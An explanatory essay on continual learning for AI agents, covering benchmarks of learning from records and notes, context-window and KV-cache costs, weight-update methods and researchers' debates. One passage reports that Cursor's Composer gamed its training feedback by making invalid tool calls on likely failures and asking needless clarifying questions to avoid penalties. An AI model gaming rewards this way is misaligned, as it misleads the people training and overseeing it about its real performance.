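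These results show that simple context is hard to beat over a few dozen problems, the length at which it should do best. Notes and memory stores are meant for histories too long to fit in the context window, and most of these sequences were probably too short to need them.

Larger models did not reliably gain more. Sonnet gained more than Opus, Anthropic's larger model, and Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet also had the higher overall score, so Opus's smaller gain was not simply due to having less room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with its history than GPT-5.4 did without any history.

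Gain can overstate how well a system does if it starts from a low score. Sonnet with a notepad gained 18.2%, but it got only 3.5% of the way from GPT-5.4's score without history to the maximum. With its full record, it got 22.3% of the way. Even a perfect learner would fall slightly short of the maximum, because the radio task scores the agent's report against all 13 channels, and eight of them hardly transmit during the first 30 scans.

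#### Where the agents failed to learn

Results varied widely between domains. With its full record, Sonnet learned quickly in sales forecasting and steadily in radio monitoring, but gained little in the codebase, disease and poker tasks. The specialists thought the pattern in the disease task was learnable, but coincidences in the data seemed to mislead the agents. Claude Code gained 65.1% in sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database, more than any model with a full record in those two domains.

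In one common failure, an agent formed a wrong belief about its environment early on and kept it even when feedback showed that its answers were wrong. Memory systems sometimes made this worse by storing a false generalisation, or a fact that had since changed, and presenting it again later.

Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into how well an agent does on the first problem after the environment changes, when it has only older lessons to use, and how quickly it improves after that. Sonnet with a notepad carried lessons across a change best but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the full-record systems generally adapted faster, while ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full record carried almost nothing over. Notes therefore had an advantage in the situation they are designed for, even though their average gain was lower.

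The study doesn't settle whether agents lack training or a capability, because Asawa and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary their training. A gain of 25% could mean that reading a record is a poor substitute for learning. It could also mean that laboratories have rarely trained models on sequences of related tasks, where a lesson from one task helps with the next. All five models had frozen weights, but their gains from the full record ranged from 6% to 25%, so frozen weights don't fix how much a model learns from its history.

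### Longer sequences and longer runs

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses longer sequences, with 100 tasks in each of five fields: healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. The tasks get harder and are ordered so that later ones can reuse skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent sees the grader's feedback and can write or revise "skills", documents that describe how to do something.

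Keeping this experience helped in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. On average it raised the score by 0.078, or about 17%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7 in mathematics, where the score dropped very slightly. To test whether the written skills mattered, Guan and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex in three fields with its record and feedback but did not let it write skills.

| GPT-5.3-Codex in law, finance and healthcare | Average score |
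|---|---|
| Fresh start for every task | 0.466 |
| Record and feedback only | 0.605 |
| Record, feedback and written skills | 0.602 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the record and feedback. Written skills helped on some tasks that needed an exact output, such as the program-checked healthcare tasks, where the score rose from 0.25 to 0.50. They did worse on open-ended answers, perhaps because they were too closely tailored to what earlier graders had rewarded.

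Some of the gain may also come from learning what form of answer the grader rewards. In finance, GPT-5.3-Codex improved by 0.416 on questions with a numerical answer but by only 0.038 on those that a model graded against a list of criteria. Workers also have to learn how their employer wants things done, but that is a smaller improvement than learning to do the work better.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote 384 skills across the five fields, while GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and reused them more often. GPT-4o tended to write a new skill for each task instead of combining similar ones. This compares only two models, but it suggests that models get better at keeping notes from one generation to the next.

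ByteDance's Seed research group studied much longer runs in *EdgeBench* (2026), which gives agents at least 12 hours for each of 134 tasks in areas such as science, software and professional work. The agent can test its work locally and submit it to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. The group left out tasks that depend mainly on a graphical interface, so the results provide little evidence about computer use.

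An agent's score can rise over 12 hours because the agent is learning or because it gets lucky after many tries. To separate the two, the Seed researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. It either worked continuously or made six separate two-hour attempts, each from scratch, with the best result kept. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the best of six attempts averaged 36.1.

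The researchers attribute the 6.9-point difference to accumulated experience, but some of it may come from the files the continuous run kept. An agent with a half-finished program is better off than one starting again, even if it has learned nothing.

In another comparison, Opus 4.8 attempted 42 tasks with either a 200,000-token or a million-token context window. It could save files and notes in both cases, so the main difference was how much of the record it could see before compaction. It scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Notes and summaries evidently didn't replace everything the smaller window dropped. But the gap didn't grow with more rounds of compaction, so the losses don't seem to have built up.

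The researchers also found that newer models improve faster within a run. They chose 18 tasks on which models started with similar scores of around 7 points and measured each model's gain over two hours. That gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Overall, it doubled roughly every three months.

If this measures learning, it is good evidence for the training-gap explanation, since the weights did not change during any run. But a model can also gain more in two hours by programming better or working faster, without learning more from feedback. The researchers' best evidence against this explanation is that a larger share of newer models' submissions were improvements, although greater skill could produce that too.

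### The case that context is enough

Amodei thinks in-context learning may be most of what agents need. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he compared it to how people learn on the job, but called it a little weaker and more short-term. He said a million tokens can be equivalent to days of human learning. He expects in-context learning and the broad skills models get from training to be enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. He also thinks there is a good chance that laboratories will work out within a year or two how to make a single model learn on the job.

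Amodei's main example is software. A new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, while an agent can read the code into its context window and start work. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model hasn't been at the company for a year. Patel replied that software is unusual because the code is a written record of most of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei thought this supported his point, because it meant the agent could get everything it needed from its context.

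They disagree more about jobs without such a record. Patel asked when an AI could match a video editor who had spent six months learning his and his audience's tastes. Amodei described an agent that would gather the information itself by looking at earlier interviews, reading what people say online, studying past edits and asking Patel and his staff questions. He guessed that this was one to three years away and said it would require agents to become much more reliable at using computers. An agent that can't navigate a desktop can't collect this information, so poor computer use would also hold back this kind of learning.

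Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, saying that the kind of learning Patel describes doesn't matter for the path AI progress is on. He calls continual learning a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that researchers find irresistible whether or not it needs solving. *Transformer* quotes his prediction that scaling up existing systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

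Laboratories could also train models to use notes better. After finishing a task, a model would write notes, and a fresh copy would use them to attempt related tasks. The reward would depend on how well both copies did, with a small penalty for long notes. Including some unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. This would require a different way of scoring attempts but not a new kind of model. Wu and colleagues got an encouraging small gain from training a model to write reminders. However, they tested notes within one task, which is easier than deciding what will be useful in tasks a month later.

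Epoch AI thinks larger context windows would help too, because a model would not have to summarise so aggressively. It suggests that a model could also use idle time to reorganise what it has stored and look for connections. Epoch AI reported that context lengths were growing about 30-fold a year, but growth in the largest windows seems to have slowed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in about 2 million tokens in 2024, and Transformer put the largest windows at 1 to 2 million in early 2026. Google also had a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but did not release it because it cost too much to run.

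### The saxophone argument

Patel's best-known objection, from his June 2025 essay, uses the example of teaching a child to play the saxophone. Normally she blows into it, listens to the sound and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that pupil fails, the teacher improves the notes for the next one. Patel argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became, and that this is how users have to teach language models.

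He says his own video editors became good by noticing many small things about what he and the audience liked. He doubts that a text summary can carry that kind of knowledge, except perhaps in software, where most of the relevant information is already text. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

The analogy fits notes and compaction best, because a fresh copy of the model reads someone else's description of what happened. It fits the full record less well, because the model can see its own attempts and their results, which is closer to the same pupil carrying on with the lesson. Patel's own writing sessions show that models do learn this way, though he complains that the learning disappears.

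The pupils in the story also start out unable to play, whereas a language model has already read an enormous amount of writing. It is more like an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who would be helped a lot by notes on how the band plays each song. How much notes help with a given job depends on how much of the job consists of facts about the workplace and how much is skill that the model doesn't have yet. "Prices for electronics are in cents" fits easily into a note. "Cut the dull parts" does too, but it helps only if the agent can already recognise what Patel finds dull.

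*Continual Learning Bench* mostly tests the first sort of knowledge. Sonnet's 18% gain with a notepad shows that notes can pass on facts about an unfamiliar environment, but gives little evidence of whether they can pass on taste or technique. The poker task comes closest to testing a skill, and even the best system gained very little on it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Patel that an inability to learn on the job is usually not what limits agents. In mid-2025, models failed at software tasks that take a person three hours, and he thought this was because they were bad agents or got confused. Software time horizons have since grown beyond what METR's tests can measure, even though models still run with frozen weights. That supports Greenblatt's view for software. But METR's tasks don't require months of familiarity with a particular employer, so they can't measure how much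 agents lose by lacking that familiarity.

### How long a window lasts and what it costs

Whether context could replace six months of experience depends partly on how much experience would fit. A window of 15 million tokens, several times larger than the largest in early 2026, would hold 500 days of a job that produces 30,000 tokens a day.

That figure covers only what a person reads. Epoch AI uses the same 30,000 tokens for a day's reading and adds 60,000 for a worker's own thoughts, assuming six hours of thinking at the speed of speech. It rounds the total up to 100,000. Recording the screen uses far more tokens, since Epoch AI assumes 250 per image and two images per second.

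| What the window stores | Rate | How long 15 million tokens would last |
|---|---|---|
| Text the worker reads | 30,000 tokens a day | 500 days |
| Reading and thinking | 100,000 tokens a day | 150 days |
| Recording of the screen | 500 tokens a second | 8 hours 20 minutes |

With text alone, the window would hold between five months and well over a year of work. That is about the right length, since Patel notes in his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that many employers say new staff take six months or more to become worth their cost. With a screen recording at two frames per second, the window would hold about one day. Agents usually get far fewer images than that, with one screenshot per action. At 250 tokens each, 60,000 screenshots would fit in 15 million tokens, enough for 120 tasks of 500 steps. If the tasks were as long as those in *OSWorld 2.0*, that would be about five weeks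 of human work, though the agent's reasoning would also use tokens and reduce the total.

The larger problem is the memory that a model needs to use such a long record. For every token in the window, each layer of the model computes a "key", which later tokens use to judge whether the earlier token is relevant, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. Servers store these in fast memory, called the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Denneman (2026), in *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory*, works out the size for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights:

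$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

The first 2 is for the key and the value. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values. Each key or value contains 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. This comes to about 320 KB per token, as Patel also calculates for Llama 3 70B. A window of 15 million tokens would therefore need about 4.9 terabytes without compression, while the model's weights take only 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one agent's history would fill 35 of these chips.

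Sharing this memory between users is difficult. As Sebastian Raschka points out, everyone on a server can use the same copy of the weights, but each active session needs its own cache. A thousand employees with a thousand agents would need nearly five thousand terabytes if all of them were working at once. The model must also read the cache for every token it generates, which makes each step of the agent's work slower or more expensive.

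Newer designs need less memory per token. According to Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, DeepSeek-V3 uses 68.6 KB per token, even though it has almost ten times as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B. Its cache for 15 million tokens would take just over a terabyte, or the memory of about eight H200s. This fits Amodei's description of longer contexts as an engineering problem, though an expensive one. The same 15 million tokens would take up about 60 megabytes as plain text on a disk. This is why memory stores are so cheap, but the model can use only the text it loads into the window.

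Patel uses the size of the cache to argue that context can't be the long-term answer. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per training token. The cache uses about 35 million times as much space for each token it holds. He says people don't keep a complete transcript of their working lives and learn partly by compressing experience into general lessons. He therefore expects models to need a way to store what they learn in a session in their weights.

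The 35-million-fold difference overstates how much more the model keeps in context. A server can rebuild the cache exactly from the weights and the original text, so the cache contains no information about the session beyond the text. The text holds about 4 bytes per token, roughly 400 times as much as the weights can. Most of the cache is there to save time, so it could be compressed a lot. Epoch AI suggests that models could learn a compact cache to hold experience that is hard to summarize in writing.

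Cheaper storage would make a 500-day record affordable, but the model would still have to learn from it. The tests by Asawa, Guan and the Seed group stop at about a hundred tasks or three days of work, so they don't show whether a model would learn as much from such a record as a person learns from six months in a job.

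## Learning on the job by changing the model's weights

Developers could also store what an agent learns in its weights, which already hold everything the model learned in training. An agent that had filed ten claims would start the eleventh with slightly different weights and would no longer need a note about large scans. The weights would not take up more space as the agent learned more. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, which could include improving through notes and memory stores. Patel reserves the term for learning that changes the weights.

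### Why deployed models do not learn from use

A company can run a training step on a deployed model at any time, but the step also affects the model's other knowledge. A network spreads each skill over many weights and uses the same weights for many skills, so an update that teaches it one employer's rules on hotel bills also shifts weights that it uses for French or arithmetic. This does little harm during pretraining because later batches include more French and arithmetic, but no such batches follow after release. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer reports some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

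In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 quiz facts, one after another, by ordinary training on all its weights. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%.

Mixing old training data in with the new prevents much of this forgetting, but the amount of old data grows as the model learns. A modern model has also been through several stages of training, including pretraining, instruction-following and safety, and data from each would need to be mixed in. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, treats forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, since a network of limited size has to lose some old knowledge to make room for new.

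One job also provides little training data. The claims website might reject a large scan once in ten claims, and a person would remember the rejection. Lin and colleagues point out that such data are scarce and narrow, which makes repeated updates more likely to damage general abilities. They had to write 64 paraphrases of each fact to fill a single training batch. A model can often learn a rule from one example in its context window, but it needs more examples to learn the same rule through changes to its weights.

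Separate weights for each customer would also be awkward to run. A server handles many users at once because they share one set of weights, and the LessWrong post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that individual versions would break this sharing. Memory is the smaller problem, since a thousand private copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B would take 140 terabytes, about 1/35 of what a thousand 15-million-token caches would need.

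Companies also test a model before release, and the results apply only to the weights they tested. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, said at Davos in 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Some users would try to teach it bad behaviour on purpose. The overhang post describes a subtler danger, that learning changes how a model categorises things. A model that reliably refuses a harmful request might stop refusing once it learns to classify the request as something else, even if nobody has trained it to be less careful.

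### Learning from all users at once

The coding company Cursor has found a way around the shortage of data. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Cursor trains the model on whether people accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

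$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted.

The method needs fresh data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version and collected responses to it every 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per version. An office that filed 1,000 expense claims a month would need about 2,000 years to file 25 million. The comparison is crude, because a claim contains far more information than a keystroke, but a model clearly can't learn this way from a single office.

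The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new model for regressions and releases it. When Cursor compared versions among its users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

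Composer also learned to game its users' feedback. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Cursor caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. These episodes illustrate the safety concern. Cursor could run its tests on one new version every few hours, but it would have a thousand versions to test if each of a thousand customers had separate weights.

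*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes Cursor's Composer 2.5 as a rival to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at coding. However, the published gains from real-time RL are for the earlier Composer 1.5.

This is learning from deployment, but it differs from learning one user's job, because every user's response contributes to the same objective and everyone gets the same new model. The process can teach Composer that programmers dislike unnecessary edits, but it is much less suited to teaching it that one firm's finance team wants breakfasts listed separately, because few other users would reinforce that lesson and some would contradict it. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor also expects each user to respond less often but more clearly, because they will be judging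 a finished result.

Shared learning fits the training-gap explanation well. Cursor's engineers say the user is the hardest part of a training environment to simulate, and real use provides actual users.

### Changing only a small part of the model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix *W* multiplies it by

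$$W' = W + BA$$

instead, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, *B* and *A* have about 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many. An adapter is small enough to keep one per customer, and an operator can remove it to get the original model back.

An adapter affects everything the model does while it is in place, so the model can still forget. When Lin and colleagues taught their 1,000 facts with LoRA, the general-knowledge score fell by 71%. An adapter can also hold only a limited amount. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend recipes but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA replaces the training run with a second network that reads a document and produces an adapter. This makes updates faster, but whatever the model learns still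 has to fit in the adapter.

Sparse memory fine-tuning, the method Lin and colleagues propose, aims to change only the weights that store the new fact. They replaced part of one middle layer of the model with a table of a million slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up a few dozen matching slots and combines their contents. When a new fact arrives, the method counts which slots the model uses for it and gives slot *i* the score

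$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

where *c(i)* is how often the new batch uses the slot, |*B*| is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000 here) and *n(i)* is how many of those also use the slot. A slot that appears in all 1,000 gets a score of zero, since log(1001/1001) = 0. It probably does something general, such as grammar. A slot that appears in only ten gets a multiplier of about 4.5. The method updates the 500 highest-scoring slots, 0.05% of the table, and leaves everything else unchanged.

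The general-knowledge score then fell by 11%, compared with 89% for full training and 71% for LoRA, while the model learned at least as many of the new facts. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot the model had used, it learned about as much but forgot more. They also had the model learn from 1,824 document passages, one at a time. Full training and LoRA matched the new method on questions about the documents but reduced the model's performance on other tasks more.

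Lin and colleagues built the memory table into the model before pretraining, which would be expensive for a company with an existing model. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already pretrained and again reports rapid learning with little forgetting. Both papers tested factual recall. A rule about scans is a fact, but knowing which receipts look suspicious is closer to a skill, and these results give little evidence about whether a few hundred slots could hold a skill.

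### Models that update themselves as they read

Google's Titans design gives the model a second, smaller network whose weights change while the model is in use. The main network reads the current stretch of text as usual, and the small one stores what came earlier. For each piece of text, the model produces a key *k*, which works like a label, and a value *v*, the content to remember. The small network *M* tries to predict *v* from *k*. If it predicts badly, the text was surprising and its weights change a lot. In simplified form,

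$$S_t = \eta S_{t-1} - \theta \nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t\rVert^2$$

$$M_t = (1-\alpha)M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The first line combines the latest surprise with a decaying record of earlier ones. The second shrinks the memory's old weights by a fraction *α* and adds the result of the first line. Training in advance teaches the model what to store and how fast to forget.

A fine-tuned version of Titans answered over 90% of questions correctly on BABILong, a test of combining facts scattered through texts of up to a million tokens. Its memory stays the same size as the text gets longer, whereas a KV cache grows. However, each user needs a separate copy of the memory, and updating it takes extra computation.

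The Nested Learning paper, by the same researchers, divides more of the model into parts that learn at different speeds. In a standard transformer, attention adapts to every new token but retains nothing afterwards, while the trained weights never change during use. The paper's new model, Hope, has a chain of blocks between these extremes, some updating after short stretches of text and others after long ones. What the model learns quickly can then pass gradually into the slower blocks, which are less likely to lose it.

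The most relevant experiment for learning on the job used Hope's memory blocks in a version of Llama 3. The model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material, from examples in its context. An ordinary model lost much of its ability in Manchu after Kalamang was introduced. With three levels of memory blocks, the model nearly recovered its score from learning one language alone. Hope also scored above 90% on BABILong with texts of 10 million tokens. GPT-4 fails at 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, but Hope had been fine-tuned for the test, so the results aren't directly comparable.

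Both designs are forms of test-time training, in which a model takes training steps on the material it is working with. The simplest form would take a model with a short context window and fine-tune it on everything it processes. More elaborate forms also prepare the model for these steps during its original training.

| Method | Largest model in the tests | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
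| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion weights | Recall of new facts and documents |
| Titans | 760 million | Language prediction, facts in long texts |
| Hope | 1.3 billion | Language prediction, reasoning, long texts |
| Hope's memory blocks in Llama 3 | 8 billion | New categories, two new languages |

Current leading models are far larger. Transformer cites an estimate of a trillion weights for Gemini 3 Pro. A more important limitation than the small scale is that the tests did not measure whether a model improves with practice. A model that remembers a fact from nine million tokens ago has a better memory, but it may not do its tenth expense claim better than its first.

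### Transferring a session into the weights

By the end of a long session, a model with the full record in its context behaves better than the same model starting fresh. On-policy self-distillation trains the fresh model to behave like the one with the record, in four steps.

1. The agent works through a session, leaving a record *c* of its actions, results and corrections.
2. The same model attempts a task *q* without the record. This copy is the student, and its output is *y*.
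3. The model reads the student's attempt with the record in its context window and works out, at every token, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. This copy is the teacher.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference between the two.

The quantity to reduce is

$$L = \sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid q, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

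where *π* gives the model's probabilities for the next token, *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is what the student has written so far and *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student is 80% likely to enter a hotel bill as a single item. The teacher, which has the website's rejection in its record, is only 5% likely to do so. The update makes a large change at that point and little or none where student and teacher already agree.

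In his 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gives two reasons to prefer this to RL. It doesn't need an automatic check on the result, which most real work lacks, and it provides a signal at every token instead of one reward for the whole attempt. It also avoids a weakness of training directly on the session's transcript. Workers don't get better at a job by memorising everything that happened each day, and the student only has to act as the teacher would, not reproduce the transcript.

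Once the student makes an error, though, the rest of its attempt follows from that error, and the teacher's judgments of those later steps become less useful. Patel mentions a proposed fix in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) applies the idea to demonstrations, which only the teacher sees. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), which reviews this line of work, reports that such training causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. It also describes a system that repeatedly extracts lessons from an agent's interactions and trains them into the model's weights. It cautions that these methods keep adding experience to a model of fixed size.

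Later papers are more sceptical. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) links failures in models that reason before answering to a loss of branching into alternative lines of thought. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that a training signal at every token has limits when a model trains on a series of tasks. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) favours a competing approach that merges models' weights.

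A more basic limit is that the student can learn from the teacher only what the teacher learned in context. Distillation would therefore preserve only the modest gains that Asawa and colleagues measured. It could also write an agent's false beliefs into the weights, where they would be harder to find than in a file of notes.

Patel also describes a more speculative method, which he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of the user's work and practise in it, updating its weights as it goes. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, is an example of the principle. Given two hours of real play on an Atari game it hadn't seen, it would probably beat a human novice, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. But an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. If the model's copy of the claims website wrongly accepted large scans, repeated practice would train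 the model to submit scans that the real website rejects.

### Whether training can produce a learner

Some researchers think weight updates are unnecessary, because enough training could produce a frozen model that learns well in context. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues against this in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. His standard for real learning is a system such as AlphaZero, which started from random weights and became an expert at board games by playing itself. It acquired new ways of understanding these games, each building on the last, without an expert to copy.

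Suppose a transformer learns to predict the moves of such a system as the system learns an Atari game over a million steps, and the transformer's weights are then frozen. Byrnes expects the transformer to play as well as the system it watched, but not to keep improving over the next ten million moves as the system would. The system improves by changing its weights millions of times, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of those changes using only temporary calculations. An imitator with unlimited computing power could find the system's learning algorithm and run it, but training a transformer can only find the fixed weights that imitate the system most closely.

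He applies the same reasoning to people. Language models train on text by people who know category theory and by people who don't, so they can imitate someone before and after a month of studying it. But they can't imitate the learning process well enough to continue it through years of building a field that their training data don't cover.

To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines a model trained only on text that never touches linear algebra, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it could not solve problems beyond those in the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up such a chain. However much it writes down, the model starts each new pass with the same weights and has to make sense of everything again. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this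 experiment.

One commenter replied that writing does help, because it carries a conclusion from the model's last layers back to its first. A model could explain matrices to itself in terms that its early layers handle easily, and RL could reward it for writing explanations that work. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem on chains of thought supports this argument in principle, though it doesn't show that training would find such explanations. Byrnes regards the model's own notes as a longer textbook and doubts that any textbook could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model with no concept of a matrix.

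Another commenter disagreed with Byrnes, arguing that imitation could work and that the obstacle is the standard transformer, which has no large internal state it can keep updating. A model with such a state, on this view, might learn how to learn by imitation. Byrnes doubts that training would find such a learning procedure in practice. He asked for an experiment in which an imitator outperformed anything it had seen its teacher do. The commenter who offered one later conceded that he had misread its graph. He still thought, with less confidence, that another result in the same paper showed an imitator that had learned how to learn.

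Byrnes's argument implies that agents need a new learning algorithm that changes the weights during use, and that no amount of today's training would replace it. Self-distillation would be such an algorithm, but he doesn't expect models left to themselves to invent new concepts and train them into their own weights.

However, the argument doesn't explain well why agents fail at office tasks. Byrnes says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour software tasks by recombining what they knew, without learning anything new. Filing an expense claim is hardly more novel than those tasks. He is describing a limit on inventing a new science, or perhaps on mastering a very unusual codebase, and models could learn to file expense claims long before they reach that limit.

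### Whether weight-based methods are close

The overhang post argues that they may be. An overhang is a stock of techniques that could produce a sudden jump in ability once someone combines them at scale. According to the post, today's models have superhuman knowledge in their weights and superhuman recall in their context windows, but nothing connects the two. Titans and Hope are early attempts to connect them. The post predicts that the first uses will be shared updates, such as keeping a model current with the news, and that companies will then pay for versions trained on their own code, documents and messages.

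This position implies a new architecture, and the evidence for it is thin. The experiments are the small ones in the table, and the author calls their review of the papers shallow. The post reported early in 2026 that no frontier model learned by changing its weights in use. That March, however, Cursor described a five-hour cycle for Composer that comes close, if shared learning counts.

A commenter on the post thought data was the larger obstacle. Long training texts are mostly books, PDFs and snippets joined together, and they seldom show anyone failing, getting feedback and improving. A design like Titans might already be able to learn from experience, but nobody would know until someone trained it on examples of such learning. This is close to the training-gap explanation, applied to the skill of learning. It is also relevant to Hope's results, since a model with the right memory could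 still be untrained in what to remember.

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning isn't a breakthrough. He said its ideas already existed and that it probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". In his view, people still prepare the data for these systems and decide which parts update and when. A real learner would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving and learn without overwriting earlier lessons. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that what he had presented would be enough.

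Liu's criticism goes beyond architecture. An agent that has just had a claim returned must decide whether the cause was its own mistake, a change in policy or a careless reviewer, and only the first two are worth learning. Neither sparse memory nor Hope's fast and slow blocks can make that judgment. Agents could gain this ability from more training on ambiguous feedback, or they could need a learning method that nobody has invented. Liu thinks researchers don't know how to solve this problem.

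Patel proposes more training first, followed by learning on the job. RL in simulated environments can make an agent competent enough to attempt unfamiliar work, notice when it is stuck and try something else, though it won't teach the agent every job. Companies then deploy the agent in real workplaces. After a week, a user approves or rejects its work. If the user approves, the base model absorbs what the agent learned, through self-distillation, dreaming or some later method. The next version can attempt tasks slightly further from what it already knows and learn from those in turn. Patel considers it wasteful that 30–50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users without improving the model.

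In his account, the first stage needs more training and the second needs a new training objective. He thinks longer contexts and better ways of compressing them would help, but he doesn't see architecture as the main bottleneck, because researchers already have several workable ideas for it.

The weekly approval is a weak point in the plan because a single yes or no gives very little information about which of the agent's conclusions were right, and Composer learned to exploit much more frequent feedback. Self-distillation supplies more detail, but that detail comes from the model's own judgment of the session. The second stage therefore depends on agents drawing mostly correct lessons in context, an ability that Asawa and colleagues found to be weak.

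## How to tell an untrained skill from an absent one

Asawa and colleagues found that agents learn only a little from their own records. This could be because laboratories never trained them to do so, or because no amount of training would teach them. To tell these cases apart, researchers first have to define a missing ability.

### Three senses of "missing"

An agent might file its eleventh expense claim no better than its first, even with the previous ten in its context window. Its current weights may lack the ability to improve, but the laboratory may be able to train that ability with its usual methods, which it hasn't yet applied to similar tasks. Microsoft's date pickers were such a case, since practice on some designs raised the model's score on others.

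Training may also fail to reward the ability because its objective, the score that training tries to raise, doesn't measure it. Standard RL scores each attempt separately, so a model gets no reward for ending the tenth claim with a note that would help with later ones. More of the same training would not teach it to write such notes, but a different score might.

Or the architecture may be unable to produce the ability with any setting of its weights. Byrnes claims, for example, that transformers with frozen weights cannot develop new fields of knowledge.

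The training-gap explanation is that the current weights lack the skill because models have had too little training. It is wrong only if models can't learn the skill with the current objective or architecture, so a failure by today's models doesn't refute it.

Andrej Karpathy ran into an early version of the problem at OpenAI, which he co-founded. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he describes working on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, before useful language models existed. The agent pressed keys more or less at random, hardly ever earned a reward and so learned nothing. Today's computer-use agents do learn, because RL now starts from a language model that already represents a great deal about text and the world. An observer of the early agent could have said it lacked a capability, and would have been right that more RL wouldn't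 supply it. Much of what was missing came from training on a different objective, predicting text. But network designs also improved over the same years, so the example doesn't cleanly separate the effects of objective and architecture.

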